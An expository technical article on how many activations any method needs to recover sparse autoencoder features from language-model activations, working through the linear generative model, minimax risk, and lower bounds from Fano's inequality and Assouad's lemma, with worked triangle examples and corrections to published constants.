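# How many activations are needed to recover sparse autoencoder features, and when no method can recover them

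## What a sparse autoencoder estimates and what counts as recovery

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers called an activation. Interpretability researchers want to know what those numbers mean. Looking at single entries rarely helps, because the same entry tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a much larger learned set. Some of these directions track things a person can name, such as legal citations or percentage signs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a large one with 16 million learned directions, trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens.

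It is harder to tell whether the learned directions are the ones the network uses to build its activations. One way to make this question precise is to assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions plus noise, then ask how many activations any method would need to find those directions. Statisticians call this problem dictionary learning, and they have proved limits that apply to every method, including sparse autoencoders.

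### Three features in two dimensions

The best-known source of this assumption is *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat a feature (roughly, a property of the input) as a direction in the space of activations. A layer can then hold more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. They trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

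A triangle is enough to see how this works. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, place three directions of length one in a plane, 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Any two of the three directions have inner product −½. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0), and its inner products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative numbers are interference. Setting them to zero (an operation called ReLU) gives the correct strengths, 2, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the inner products are ½, ½ and −1, so the same procedure finds the right two features but at half their true strength. If all three features are equally active, they cancel, and the activation is the same as when none are active. Because features that are active together interfere in these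 ways, superposition works only when most features are off most of the time.

All of this assumes that the directions are known. Someone who has only the activations sees dots in a plane. If features fire one at a time, the dots lie along three rays from the origin, and the directions are easy to see. Noise scatters the dots around the rays, a rare feature leaves few dots on its ray, and features that fire together put dots between the rays. These problems make up most of the difficulty in the real case, though a language model has thousands of dimensions and perhaps millions of rays.

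### The linear generative model

In general form the assumption is

y = Dx + n

where y is an activation, the columns of D are the features, x holds their strengths and n is noise. This is the linear generative model. The letters follow Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015), in *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*. For a sense of the sizes involved, the last column of the table gives the values in a test by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, who generated artificial activations from features that they had chosen themselves.

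| Symbol | Meaning | Triangle, one feature at a time | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | numbers in one activation | 2 | 100 |
| p | features, the columns of the dictionary D, each of length one | 3 | 3,200 |
| s | nonzero entries in the code x | 1 | 20 on average |
| θ_j | firing rate: the probability that feature j is active on a random token | 1/3 | 0.00625 in the simpler of two versions |
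| σ² | variance of the noise in each coordinate | 0 | 0 |
| N | activations available to the method | any | set by the length of training |

The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the expected squared length of Dx divided by that of the noise, which is mσ².

In a real model, "noise" includes everything the sparse sum leaves out, and this remainder may not be random or independent of x. Some features may also need more than one dimension. The N draws are also assumed to be independent, but neighbouring tokens in a document share a topic, a language and an author, so a million tokens of running text probably carry less information than a million independent draws.

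### The autoencoder as an estimator

A standard sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a list z of latent strengths, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation ŷ:

z = ReLU(W(y − b) + c)

ŷ = D̂z + b

Here W is the encoder's matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and each column of D̂ is the decoder direction of one latent. Training adjusts all of these to make the average of

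‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

as small as possible. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the latent strengths, and it pushes most of them to zero. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant called TopK, which drops the penalty and simply keeps the k largest strengths for each activation. One of their reasons is that the L1 penalty also shrinks the strengths that ought to stay.

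Classical dictionary learning, as Jung and colleagues write it, minimises the total squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute strengths, jointly over the dictionary and a separate code for each of the N activations. The autoencoder minimises nearly the same quantity, but it computes every code with the same matrix multiplication and threshold instead of optimising each one freely. After training, D̂ is a function of the N activations and the random seed, and its columns estimate the columns of D. A sparse autoencoder is an estimator in this sense, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) analyses it as one.

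The two do not match exactly. The researcher chooses the number of latents without knowing p. Jung and colleagues assume codes that average to zero, so a feature's strength can be positive or negative. ReLU allows only nonnegative strengths, so an autoencoder needs two latents with opposite directions to represent such a feature. Jung and colleagues also assume that the method is given p and the probability distribution of the codes, but an autoencoder is given neither. This last difference does not weaken their lower bounds, because a method cannot do better with less information.

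### Three standards of success

Researchers who report that an autoencoder works well may mean any of three things. The first is low reconstruction error, which is the easiest to measure because it needs only the activations. It is usually restated as explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction accounts for. It is also the weakest evidence of the three. If we turn the triangle by 30° and use the three turned directions as decoder directions, every point of the plane is still a sum of two of them with nonnegative strengths. A perfect reconstruction therefore exists with k = 2, even though all three directions are wrong. (An L1 penalty would favour the true triangle here if features fire one at a time, because the penalty for feature 1 at strength 1 is 1 with the true directions and 1.15 + 0.58 = 1.73 with the turned ones.) Gao and colleagues point out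 that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 has a latent for every possible direction, so it reconstructs perfectly but reveals no structure. In the more realistic version of the test by Korznikov and colleagues, where firing rates vary widely, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

Closeness to the true dictionary is what "recovery" ought to mean. Order and sign have to be set aside first. Swap two columns of D along with the matching entries of x, or flip the sign of a column and its entry, and y does not change. So the comparison pairs latents with features, flipping signs where needed, in whichever way gives the smallest total distance. (If strengths can only be positive, the sign is no longer free.) Theorists then report squared distance and experimenters report the cosine of the angle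 between the two directions. For vectors of length one these are the same measurement:

‖d̂ − d‖² = ‖d̂‖² + ‖d‖² − 2 d̂·d = 2 − 2 cos(d̂, d)

For unit vectors, a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a squared distance of 0.2, and a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to 0.6. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space have a cosine near 0 and a squared distance near 2. The rotated triangle has a cosine of 0.87 and a squared distance of 0.27, an error that looks small only because a plane has just two dimensions.

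Adding the squared distances over all p features gives the squared Frobenius distance between the dictionaries, ‖D̂ − D‖², which equals 2p times one minus the average cosine. If a theorem shows that this total is above ε, then the average cosine is below 1 − ε/(2p). Very different outcomes can have the same average, however. An average squared distance of 0.2 could mean that every feature has a match with cosine 0.9, or that nine tenths of the features are recovered perfectly and the rest are missing altogether.

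Recovery scores also depend on how features are paired with latents. Korznikov and colleagues score each feature by its cosine with the nearest latent, without requiring that different features get different latents. Their test autoencoder had exactly as many latents as there were features, which limits how much this can inflate the score. A wide enough autoencoder passes such a test automatically. For example, 360 latents spaced one degree apart put some latent within half a degree of any feature in the plane, but don't show which of the 360 are features.

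For a real language model, D is unknown, so researchers instead measure how well two trained autoencoders agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs that differed only in the random seed. They matched the latents one to one, using an algorithm that maximises the average cosine, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. The share was 42% on the small model Pythia 160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoder was larger.

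If two runs both come close to the true features, they must also be fairly close to each other, so poor agreement suggests that at least one run is inaccurate. But two fairly accurate runs can still fail an agreement test. Two latents that each have cosine 0.9 with the same feature can have a cosine as low as 0.62 with each other, which fails the 0.7 test, although about 0.81 is typical in many dimensions if their errors are independent. Good agreement doesn't show that either run is accurate, because two runs with the same bias can agree on the same wrong direction. Runs that disagree on individual latents can also still recover real structure. In a synthetic model from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), different seeds recovered the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into individual latents differently.

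These standards also respond differently to more data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for three language models, one-to-one agreement kept improving substantially with more activations, while measures of how the autoencoder functions showed a different trend.

### Minimax risk, sample complexity and identifiability

To prove that no method can succeed, one needs a measure of difficulty that belongs to the problem and not to any particular method. Minimax risk is that measure. Take any method, which is to say any rule that turns N activations into a guess D̂. Find the dictionary on which its expected squared distance from the truth is largest. The minimax risk is the smallest value that this worst case can take, over all possible methods:

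ε* = min over methods D̂ of max over dictionaries D of E‖D̂(y₁, …, y_N) − D‖²

The minimax risk depends only on N, m, p, s and σ², not on any property of autoencoders. Jung and colleagues avoid the ambiguity of order and sign by telling the method in advance that D lies in a small neighbourhood of a known dictionary. This information can only make estimation easier, so a lower bound on the error proved with it also holds without it. Sample complexity is the smallest N for which the minimax risk falls below a chosen tolerance.

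For some problems, no N is large enough. A dictionary is identifiable if the probability distribution of the activations determines it, up to order and sign. The triangle is identifiable when its features fire one at a time, but not when all three are active on every token with independent Gaussian strengths of equal variance. The activations then form a round cloud, and rotating the triangle by any angle leaves their distribution unchanged. Given two triangles that differ by a rotation, any estimate must miss at least one of them by at least half the distance between them, so the minimax risk stays above a fixed positive number however large N is.

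Nelson and colleagues instead call an autoencoder identifiable if two independent trainings on unlimited data would yield nearly the same decoder and the same codes, up to order and sign. Because this definition requires only that the trainings agree, anyone can test it without knowing D. They also prove that the codes can be unstable even when the dictionary is stable. In the triangle, for example, d₁ + d₂ equals −d₃, so if strengths may be negative, one activation has two different sparse codes even when the dictionary is known exactly.

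### Four obstacles

A feature that is missing from a trained autoencoder may be missing for any of four reasons.

The sample may be too small. No method can find a feature that is never active in the sample. If all p features share the firing rate θ, it takes on the order of (1/θ) log p activations for each to be active at least once. With the values in the table, including p = 3,200, that is about 1,300 activations.

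The activations may not determine the features. If two features always fire together with equal strength, the activations contain only their sum, and in three or more dimensions many other pairs of directions have the same sum.

The computation may take too long. Even when the dictionary is known, finding the best code with at most s active features is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. There are about 5 × 10⁵¹ ways to choose 20 features out of 3,200.

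The autoencoder's objective may also be lower for a solution other than the true features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) isolates this case by examining whether the solution with the lowest possible loss recovers the true features, up to reordering and unused latents. Suppose a general feature, "starts with L", and a specific one, "lion", have perpendicular directions, and "lion" fires only when the general feature does. On the word "lion", with both features at strength 1, two separate latents incur an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of 1.41λ. The merged latent therefore has the lower loss, but its cosine with the true "lion" feature is 0.71.

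Low agreement between two runs is not enough to tell which of these is at work. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the many local optima of the loss, which are a computational obstacle, but too few samples or an undetermined dictionary could also cause it. The cause affects what a researcher should do next. Only sample size and identifiability limit every method, because the minimax risk is taken over all rules for turning data into a dictionary, however long they take to run. A better algorithm may overcome a computational obstacle in the cases that arise in practice, and a researcher can avoid the limits of an objective by using a different one.

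## How Fano's and Assouad's arguments bind every method

A proof that limits every method has to start from the activations, because there are infinitely many ways to turn activations into a dictionary and they can't be checked one by one. If two dictionaries produce activations with almost the same distribution, any method will often confuse them and return an estimate far from the truth. *Performance Limits of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Coding* (Jung, Eldar and Görtz, 2014) uses Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, to turn this idea into a lower bound on the minimax risk. A year later, Jung and colleagues proved a much stronger version. Assouad's lemma, another tool, gives a better constant and a separate bound for each feature.

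A lower bound holds at every finite number of activations N and needs no assumption about training. Theorems about unlimited data don't determine how many activations are needed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* proves one such theorem, which shows that the encoder and decoder directions of an autoencoder trained on N activations and another trained on a fixed fraction of them converge as N grows. The theorem assumes that all the best solutions for unlimited data share the same directions, and that training comes ever closer to the best solution for its sample. It gives no rate, so it doesn't limit how much the two autoencoders can disagree at 500 million activations, the largest budget in that paper's experiments.

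### KL divergence, mutual information and Fano's inequality

Suppose activations come from a distribution P, and someone suspects that they came from another distribution Q. An activation y is evidence for P to the extent that log(P(y)/Q(y)) is large. The average of this quantity when P is true is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = E_P[log(P(y)/Q(y))]

It is zero if P and Q are the same, and it adds up over independent activations. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

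For two Gaussian distributions with means μ and μ′ and the same variance σ² in every coordinate, the formula is simple:

KL = ‖μ − μ′‖²/(2σ²)

Suppose that feature 1 in the triangle points either along (1, 0) or 10° away from it. When it is active alone at strength 2, the two possible means are 0.35 apart. With σ² = 1, one such activation carries 0.061 nats of evidence, provided the observer knows that feature 1 is active at strength 2. A hundred of them carry 6.1 nats, or odds of roughly 400 to 1 for the true direction. If the feature fires on a third of all tokens, collecting the hundred takes about 300 tokens.

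Now suppose there are L candidate dictionaries instead of two. We pick one at random, call its label l, and generate the N activations Y from it. Identifying the dictionary without seeing Y takes log₂L bits. The mutual information I(Y; l) is the average number of bits by which Y reduces this uncertainty. It is at most the KL divergence between the data distributions of two candidates, averaged over all pairs, so Y provides little information about l when the candidates produce similar activations.

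Fano's inequality turns missing information into errors. Let P_e be the probability that the observer's best guess at l is wrong. Someone who knows l could correct the guess with a short message: one bit for whether the guess is right, and if it is wrong, at most log₂L further bits to name the true label. The uncertainty that remains after seeing Y is therefore at most 1 + P_e log₂L. It also equals log₂L − I(Y; l), and rearranging gives

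P_e ≥ 1 − (I(Y; l) + 1)/log₂L

For example, with 1,024 candidates and activations that carry 4 bits about the label, every guessing rule is wrong at least half the time. The argument doesn't depend on how the observer guesses. In *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality*, Scarlett and Cevher (2019) call the inequality the oldest tool for impossibility results of this kind and arguably the most versatile.

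### From estimating to guessing

Fano's inequality applies to guessing a label, but a dictionary learner produces a matrix of real numbers. To apply the inequality to dictionary learning, Jung and colleagues use a packing, a finite set of candidate dictionaries that are far apart yet produce similar data.

Suppose some method has a worst-case expected squared error of at most ε, and choose the packing so that any two candidates are at a squared distance of at least 8ε. Run the method on activations from one of the candidates, and take the candidate nearest to its estimate D̂ as the guess. If D̂ lies within √(2ε) of the true candidate, then every other candidate is at least √(8ε) − √(2ε) = √(2ε) away, so the guess is right. The guess can be wrong only when the squared error is 2ε or more, which is at least twice its average. A nonnegative quantity reaches twice its average at most half the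 time (this is Markov's inequality), so P_e ≤ ½. Fano's inequality then requires

I(Y; l) ≥ ½ log₂L − 1

An accurate method therefore needs activations that carry at least this many bits about the label. We can rule out such a method by finding a packing with very many candidates for which the activations carry fewer bits.

### The packing

Start from any reference dictionary D₀. A column of length one in m dimensions can tilt in m − 1 directions perpendicular to itself, so the p columns together have p(m − 1) free directions. Choose a sign for each of them, and tilt every column by the same small amount δ:

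d_j = √(1 − δ²) d₀,j + (δ/√(m−1)) Σᵢ bᵢⱼ uᵢⱼ

Here u₁ⱼ, …, u₍ₘ₋₁₎ⱼ are unit vectors perpendicular to each other and to the reference column d₀,j, and each bᵢⱼ is +1 or −1. The new column still has length one. The squared distance between two candidates is 4δ²/(m−1) times the number of signs in which they differ.

The candidates must not be too close, so any two should differ in at least a tenth of their signs. How many sign patterns can satisfy this? Draw them at random. Two random patterns usually differ in about half of their p(m−1) signs, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random variables, puts the probability that they differ in a tenth or fewer below e^(−0.32p(m−1)). With L patterns there are fewer than L² pairs. If L² times this probability is below one, some draw contains no pair that is too close. This is true for

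L = 2^(p(m−1)/5)

because L² is then only e^(0.28p(m−1)). Nobody needs to write the packing down. The proof uses only the fact that it exists.

Jung and colleagues choose δ² = 80ε/p. The largest squared distance in the packing is 4pδ² = 320ε, between two candidates that differ in every sign. The smallest squared distance is at least 32ε, which is above the 8ε that the argument requires.

Most of the progress between the two papers comes from the size of L. The 2014 packing had only e^(p/32) members, so its logarithm grew with the number of features but not with the dimension of the activations. The dictionary has about pm free parameters, and a packing that uses only a small part of this freedom gives a correspondingly small bound.

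### Revealing the codes

We still need an upper bound on I(Y; l), which requires the KL divergence between the data distributions of two candidates. If the nonzero strengths are Gaussian, the distribution of y is a mixture of Gaussians with one component for every possible set of active features, and KL divergences between such mixtures have no closed form. Jung and colleagues avoid this problem by also giving the learner the matrix X of all N codes, which it would not have in reality. X specifies which features are active on every token and how strongly.

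Like telling the learner the neighbourhood of D in advance, this can only make estimation easier, so the lower bound also holds without it. In terms of information, X is independent of the choice of dictionary, which gives

I(Y; l) = I(Y; l | X) − I(l; X | Y) ≤ I(Y; l | X)

where the bar means "given".

With X known, each activation is Gaussian with mean Dx and variance σ² per coordinate, so the simple formula applies. For one activation and two candidates D and D′, the KL divergence is ‖(D − D′)x‖²/(2σ²). Its average over codes is at most

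‖Σ_x‖ ‖D − D′‖²/(2σ²)

where Σ_x = E[xxᵀ] is the covariance matrix of the codes (they average to zero) and ‖Σ_x‖ is its largest eigenvalue. If the codes of different features are uncorrelated, this is the largest value of θ_j a_j² over all features, where a_j² is the mean squared strength of feature j when it is active. Inserting the largest distance in the packing and adding up N activations gives

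I(Y; l | X) ≤ 160 N ε ‖Σ_x‖/σ² nats, or about 231 N ε ‖Σ_x‖/σ² bits

The accurate method needs at least ½ log₂L − 1 = p(m−1)/10 − 1 bits. Comparing the two expressions gives a lower limit on ε.

### The theorem and its constants

The result is Theorem III.1 of Jung and colleagues. It assumes N independent activations from the linear generative model with Gaussian noise, codes with mean zero and a finite covariance matrix, and a true dictionary within distance r of a known reference dictionary, with r ≤ 2√p. If p(m−1) ≥ 50, then

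ε* ≥ (1/320) · min{ r², (σ²/(N‖Σ_x‖)) · (p(m−1)/10 − 1) }

Codes need not be sparse. The condition p(m−1) ≥ 50 keeps the last bracket at 4 or more.

The published proof measures the KL divergence in nats but Fano's inequality in bits, which alone would make the bound too strong by a factor of 1.44. But the proof also drops the ½ from the Gaussian formula, so it arrives at 320 where the correct figure is 160 nats, or 231 bits. Because 231 is smaller than 320, the theorem holds with the constants as printed. The constant can also be improved, because Jung and colleagues put the packing's smallest squared distance at 8ε when their construction guarantees 32ε. A tilt of δ² = 20ε/p is therefore enough, and the same proof then gives 1/80 instead of 1/320. These corrections don't change how the bound depends on N, m, p or σ².

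The first term, r²/320, reflects what the learner knew in advance. A method that ignores the activations and always returns the same dictionary from the neighbourhood has a squared error of at most 4r², so no lower bound can exceed 4r², however few activations there are. Even at the largest radius, r² = 4p, the theorem's lower bound is at most p/80, which is an average squared distance of 0.0125 per feature. The theorem can therefore rule out only average cosines above 0.994. It limits how fast a good method's error can shrink, but it cannot show that a method must fail badly.

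The second term can be read as the error from estimating p(m−1) free numbers from N observations. If each observation has noise of variance σ²/‖Σ_x‖, the total squared error is p(m−1)σ²/(N‖Σ_x‖). Jung and colleagues point out that their bound has this form apart from constants. For a fixed ratio of ‖Σ_x‖ to σ², the required sample size therefore grows in proportion to pm.

The theorem holds for any reference dictionary. Near each one, including the one a language model uses (if there is one), there are other dictionaries that no method can reliably distinguish from it using N activations. The worst case is therefore not limited to contrived sets of features that no network would use.

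The bound changes its appearance when it is stated in terms of the SNR. Suppose that exactly s features are active on each token, that every set of s features is equally likely, and that the strengths are uncorrelated with variance σ_a². Because the columns have length one, the expected squared length of Dx is sσ_a², and ‖Σ_x‖ is (s/p)σ_a². This gives σ²/‖Σ_x‖ = p/(m·SNR), and the second term becomes roughly p²/(3200·N·SNR). At a fixed SNR the sample size has to grow with the square of the number of features, because a larger dictionary has more columns to estimate and each of them is active on a smaller share of tokens. (The corollary in which Jung and colleagues state this has an extra factor of 2 and requires that the dictionary nearly preserve the length of sparse codes. The calculation needs neither, though the slack in the packing is large enough to cover the factor.)

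### Assouad's lemma

In Fano's argument, the learner must name one candidate among 2^(p(m−1)/5), and a guess with one wrong sign counts the same as a guess with half its signs wrong. In Assouad's argument, each sign is a separate yes-or-no question, and the error is the number of wrong answers.

*Transfer Learning in High-Dimensional Clustering* (2026), a paper on a different estimation problem, contains a convenient form of the lemma.

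 It concerns k unknown signs and a loss in which each wrong sign costs at least c. For sign i, compare the distribution of the data when the sign is +1 with its distribution when the sign is −1, averaging over all the other signs in both cases. The total variation distance TV between the two is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. If TV is the largest of these distances over the k signs, then

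worst-case expected loss ≥ (ck/2)(1 − TV)

The proof chooses each of the k signs by a fair coin toss. The best test for a single sign is then wrong with probability ½(1 − TV). Summing the expected losses over all k signs gives the bound, since the worst-case loss is at least as large as the average.

Total variation is awkward to compute, but Pinsker's inequality gives the upper bound TV ≤ √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence in nats. *Minimax Additive Regression under Unknown Dependent Designs* (2026) lists the inequality among its standard lemmas.

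### A bound for each feature

The following bound is a new derivation from these standard parts, not a published theorem. It fixes a feature j and gives the learner the codes X and the exact values of all the other features. Only the column d_j is unknown. As in the packing, d_j is a reference direction tilted by δ, with one unknown sign for each of the m − 1 perpendicular directions.

Any estimate d̂ gives a guess for sign i, which is the sign of d̂·uᵢ. The true value of this coordinate is ±δ/√(m−1). If the guess is wrong, the estimated value is on the wrong side of zero, so this coordinate alone adds at least c = δ²/(m−1) to the squared error. There are k = m − 1 such signs.

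Flipping one sign moves the column by a squared distance of 4δ²/(m−1). On a token where feature j has strength x_j, the mean of the activation moves by x_j times as much. The average of x_j² over all tokens is θ_j a_j², so the Gaussian formula gives, for N activations,

KL = 2Nθ_j a_j² δ²/((m−1)σ²)

This holds whatever the other signs are, and averaging over them cannot increase the total variation distance. Now choose δ so that KL = ½, which means δ² = (m−1)σ²/(4Nθ_j a_j²). Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ ½, and Assouad's lemma gives an expected squared error of at least

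½ · δ² · (1 − ½) = δ²/4 = (m−1)σ²/(16Nθ_j a_j²)

The tilt must stay small, partly because δ cannot exceed 1 and partly because of the sign of the feature itself. A fair score treats d̂ and −d̂ as the same answer. For δ ≤ ½ this leniency does not help, because the learner knows the reference direction and can already orient its estimate. With fewer than (m−1)σ²/(θ_j a_j²) activations, the choice above would make δ larger than ½. Fixing δ at ½ instead keeps the KL divergence below ½ and gives an error of at least 1/16. Both cases fit in one line:

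E‖d̂_j − d_j‖² ≥ (1/16) · min{ 1, (m−1)σ²/(Nθ_j a_j²) }

As before, the left side is the error for the worst dictionary near an arbitrary reference.

Nθ_j is the expected number of tokens on which feature j is active. If a learner could isolate n noisy copies of a_j d_j and average them, the error across the m − 1 free directions would be (m−1)σ²/(n a_j²). The bound is one sixteenth of this error, with n = Nθ_j. Only the tokens on which a feature is active give information about its direction, even when all the other features are already known.

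The bound applies to a single estimate that the learner must choose without knowing the true feature. It therefore doesn't limit a score computed by searching a very wide autoencoder for the latent closest to the true feature.

### What each route gives

To bound the error for the whole dictionary, we can give every column its own tilt and apply the lemma to all p(m−1) signs together. *Geometry, Computation, and Optimality in Stochastic Optimization* (2019) states the version of the lemma this requires, in which different wrong signs can add different amounts of error. The total error is then at least the sum of the separate bounds, so rare and weak features contribute more than common and strong ones. Theorem III.1 does not distinguish between them because it contains only ‖Σ_x‖. With uncorrelated codes, the largest θ_j a_j² sets its bound for the entire dictionary, so one frequent, strong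 feature can make that bound nearly useless.

The bound in Theorem III.1 also weakens when strengths cannot be negative, as in an autoencoder with ReLU. The proof still works if Σ_x is read as E[xxᵀ], but this matrix has one very large eigenvalue because all the strengths have positive averages. If features fire independently at the same rate θ and always with strength 1, the eigenvalue is about θ(1 + s), and the bound is about s + 1 times weaker than for codes that average to zero. The per-feature bound doesn't change because it uses only the mean square of x_j.

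Even when all features are equally common and strong, and codes average to zero, the constants differ greatly. The table gives the average squared error per feature when N is large, as a multiple of σ²/(Nθa²). The last row is roughly the error that ordinary least squares achieves when given the codes, not a lower bound.

| Argument | Multiple of σ²/(Nθa²) |
|---|---|
| Fano, Jung and colleagues in 2014 | 1/5120 |
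| Fano, Theorem III.1 as printed | (m−1)/3200 |
| Fano, Theorem III.1 with the slack removed | (m−1)/577 |
| Assouad | (m−1)/16 |
| Least squares with known codes | m−1 |

Fano's inequality is still useful because it bounds the probability of failure, while Assouad's lemma bounds only the average error. A method could have an average error of this size if it recovered every sign on half of all samples and guessed at random on the rest. By Fano's inequality, if the activations carry only a tenth of the bits needed to identify the candidate, any method picks the wrong one about nine times in ten.

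It can do this for a single feature too. Pack only column j, with 2^((m−1)/5) sign patterns that differ pairwise in at least a tenth of their places, and measure each candidate's KL divergence from the untilted column instead of from the other candidates. The same steps as before then show that, with probability at least one half, the squared error is at least

(m−11)σ²/(73Nθ_j a_j²)

as long as N is large enough to keep the tilt small. This too is a new derivation. Its constant is worse than Assouad's, but it excludes the method that is right half the time and blind otherwise, except in the borderline case.

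Fano's inequality also allows packings of more shapes than Assouad's lemma does. Assouad's lemma needs only tests between pairs, but the candidates must form a hypercube, with one independent sign per dimension (*About the Cost of Central Privacy in Density Estimation*, 2023). In *Minimax Lower Bounds on Dictionary Learning for Tensor Data*, Shakeri, Bajwa and Sarwate (2016) used Fano's inequality to study dictionaries built as a product of K smaller ones with sizes m₁ × p₁, m₂ × p₂ and so on, a structure that suits images and video. Changing one entry of a small dictionary alters many entries of the large one, so the large dictionary's entries can't all have independent signs. Their lower bound on the sample size grows with the sum of the products m_k p_k instead of with mp. For a 4,096 × 65,536 dictionary made from two of size 64 × 256, the sum is about 33,000 and mp is about 268 million.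 If language-model features had strong structure of some kind, and a method could exploit it, the requirement of order mp would no longer apply.

### What revealing the codes gives away

Both proofs give the learner the codes X, which makes the problem much easier. Chatterji and Bartlett (2017), in *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning*, observe that if either the dictionary or the codes were known, finding the other would be an ordinary regression problem. Dictionary learning is difficult because neither is known. Revealing the codes removes the difficulty of working out which features are active, but not the difficulty that comes from noise. The proofs discard the term I(l; X | Y), which measures how much the codes would add to the learner's knowledge of the dictionary after it has seen all the activations Y. This term is largest when the activations leave the codes ambiguous.

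When the triangle's activations form a round cloud, no amount of data determines the directions. The per-feature bound still falls in proportion to 1/N, because a learner who knew the strengths could find the directions by regression. With no noise, both bounds are zero. The artificial activations of Korznikov and colleagues had no noise, so neither bound can explain why their autoencoders missed features.

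When N is large, least squares with known codes comes within a factor of about 16 of the Assouad bound, so any proof that assumes the learner knows the codes X can improve the bound by at most that factor. A larger improvement requires assuming that the learner knows less. Jung and colleagues do this in a separate bound for weak signals, where the learner knows which features are active but not how strongly.

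## What the bounds say about weak and rare features

The lower bounds contain the noise variance σ² and the strengths of the features, and nobody knows either for a language model. The signal-to-noise ratio is at least easier to guess, so Jung and colleagues restate their theorem in terms of it. Their Corollary III.2 rests on the same sparse codes as the earlier conversion to SNR, with s equally strong features active on each token. The dictionary must also have the restricted isometry property: for any code x with at most s nonzero entries, the squared length of Dx lies between ½ and 1½ times that of x. If p(m−1) ≥ 50, then

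ε* ≥ (1/320) · min{ r², (2p/(SNR·N·m)) · (p(m−1)/10 − 1) }

When N is large, the right side is about p²/(1600·N·SNR). (The extra factor of 2 looks like a slip, because the paper's own inequalities for the SNR give ½.)

The p² in the corollary means that the number of activations N must grow quadratically with the number of dictionary elements p if the total squared error over the whole dictionary has to stay fixed. If each feature should instead reach the same cosine as before, the permitted total error grows with p. This cancels one factor of p, so N has to grow only linearly, to make up for the lower firing rate of each feature. In *DB-KSVD*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) adapt a classical dictionary-learning algorithm to activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model with m = 2304. They conclude from the corollary that N must grow quadratically with p, which is right for a fixed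 total error but not for a fixed cosine per feature.

The definition of SNR also varies between papers. Valentin and colleagues divide the variance of one active strength by the noise variance of one coordinate, as Jung and colleagues did in 2014. The corollary divides the total signal by the total noise, which gives a number smaller by a factor of m/s. For s = 80 and m = 2304 this factor is 29, so a reader who puts one kind of SNR into the other's formula gets a badly wrong sample size. (The 2014 theorem doesn't apply at this scale anyway. It requires m to be at least 192s(9 + 2 log(p/s)), which is about 300,000 when s = 80 and p = 16,384.)

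The per-feature bound from Assouad's lemma converts in the same way. If all features are equally strong, a_j² is mσ²·SNR/s, and the bound becomes approximately

E‖d̂_j − d_j‖² ≥ s/(16·N·θ_j·SNR)

as long as the right side is at most 1/16.

### Weak features: when the strengths are unknown

So far the learner has known every code. In Theorem III.3, Jung and colleagues tell the learner which features are active on each token but not how strongly. They assume that the active strengths are Gaussian with mean zero, that the dictionary has the restricted isometry property, and that the SNR is low. The bound is then

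ε* ≥ (1/12960) · min{ r²/s, (p/(SNR²·N·m²)) · (p(m−1)/10 − 1) }

Halving the SNR now quadruples the required sample instead of doubling it.

The case of a single feature shows why. Let y = xd + n, where only the direction d is unknown and x is Gaussian with mean zero and variance a². If d tilts slightly toward a perpendicular direction u, the component of y along u becomes correlated with x. A learner who knows x can measure this correlation directly. A learner who doesn't know x has to replace it with a guess x̂, based on the component of y along d, which is x plus noise of variance σ². The Fisher information, which measures how precisely one observation can pin down a parameter, works out for this tilt as

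E[x̂²]/σ²

where x̂ is the average value of x given y. When x is known, x̂ = x and the information is q = a²/σ². When x is unknown, the best guess shrinks the component along d by a factor of q/(1+q), and the information drops to q²/(1+q). The Cramér–Rao bound, which limits unbiased methods, is the inverse of the information, added up over the m − 1 perpendicular directions:

E‖d̂ − d‖² ≥ ((m−1)/N) · (1/q + 1/q²)

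For a strong feature, 1/q² is negligible, so not knowing the strengths makes almost no difference. For a weak feature, 1/q² dominates because guesses of the strengths are mostly noise. With one feature, q is m·SNR, so this term has the same 1/(SNR²m²) that Jung and colleagues report. Shakeri and colleagues prove both kinds of bound for structured dictionaries and write them with σ²/σ_a² and σ⁴/σ_a⁴, which shows the same change without conversion to SNR.

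The changeover comes at q = 1, where the feature is about as strong as the noise in one direction. This is a very weak signal, with an SNR of 0.035 when 80 features are active in 2,304 dimensions. The theorem covers only even weaker signals, because its proof requires q to be at most 1/(9√80), or about 1/80. The paper states this condition as an upper limit on the SNR proportional to m/(2s), but the proof gives s/(2m). Using s/(2m) lowers the limit at these sizes from 0.18 to 0.0002.

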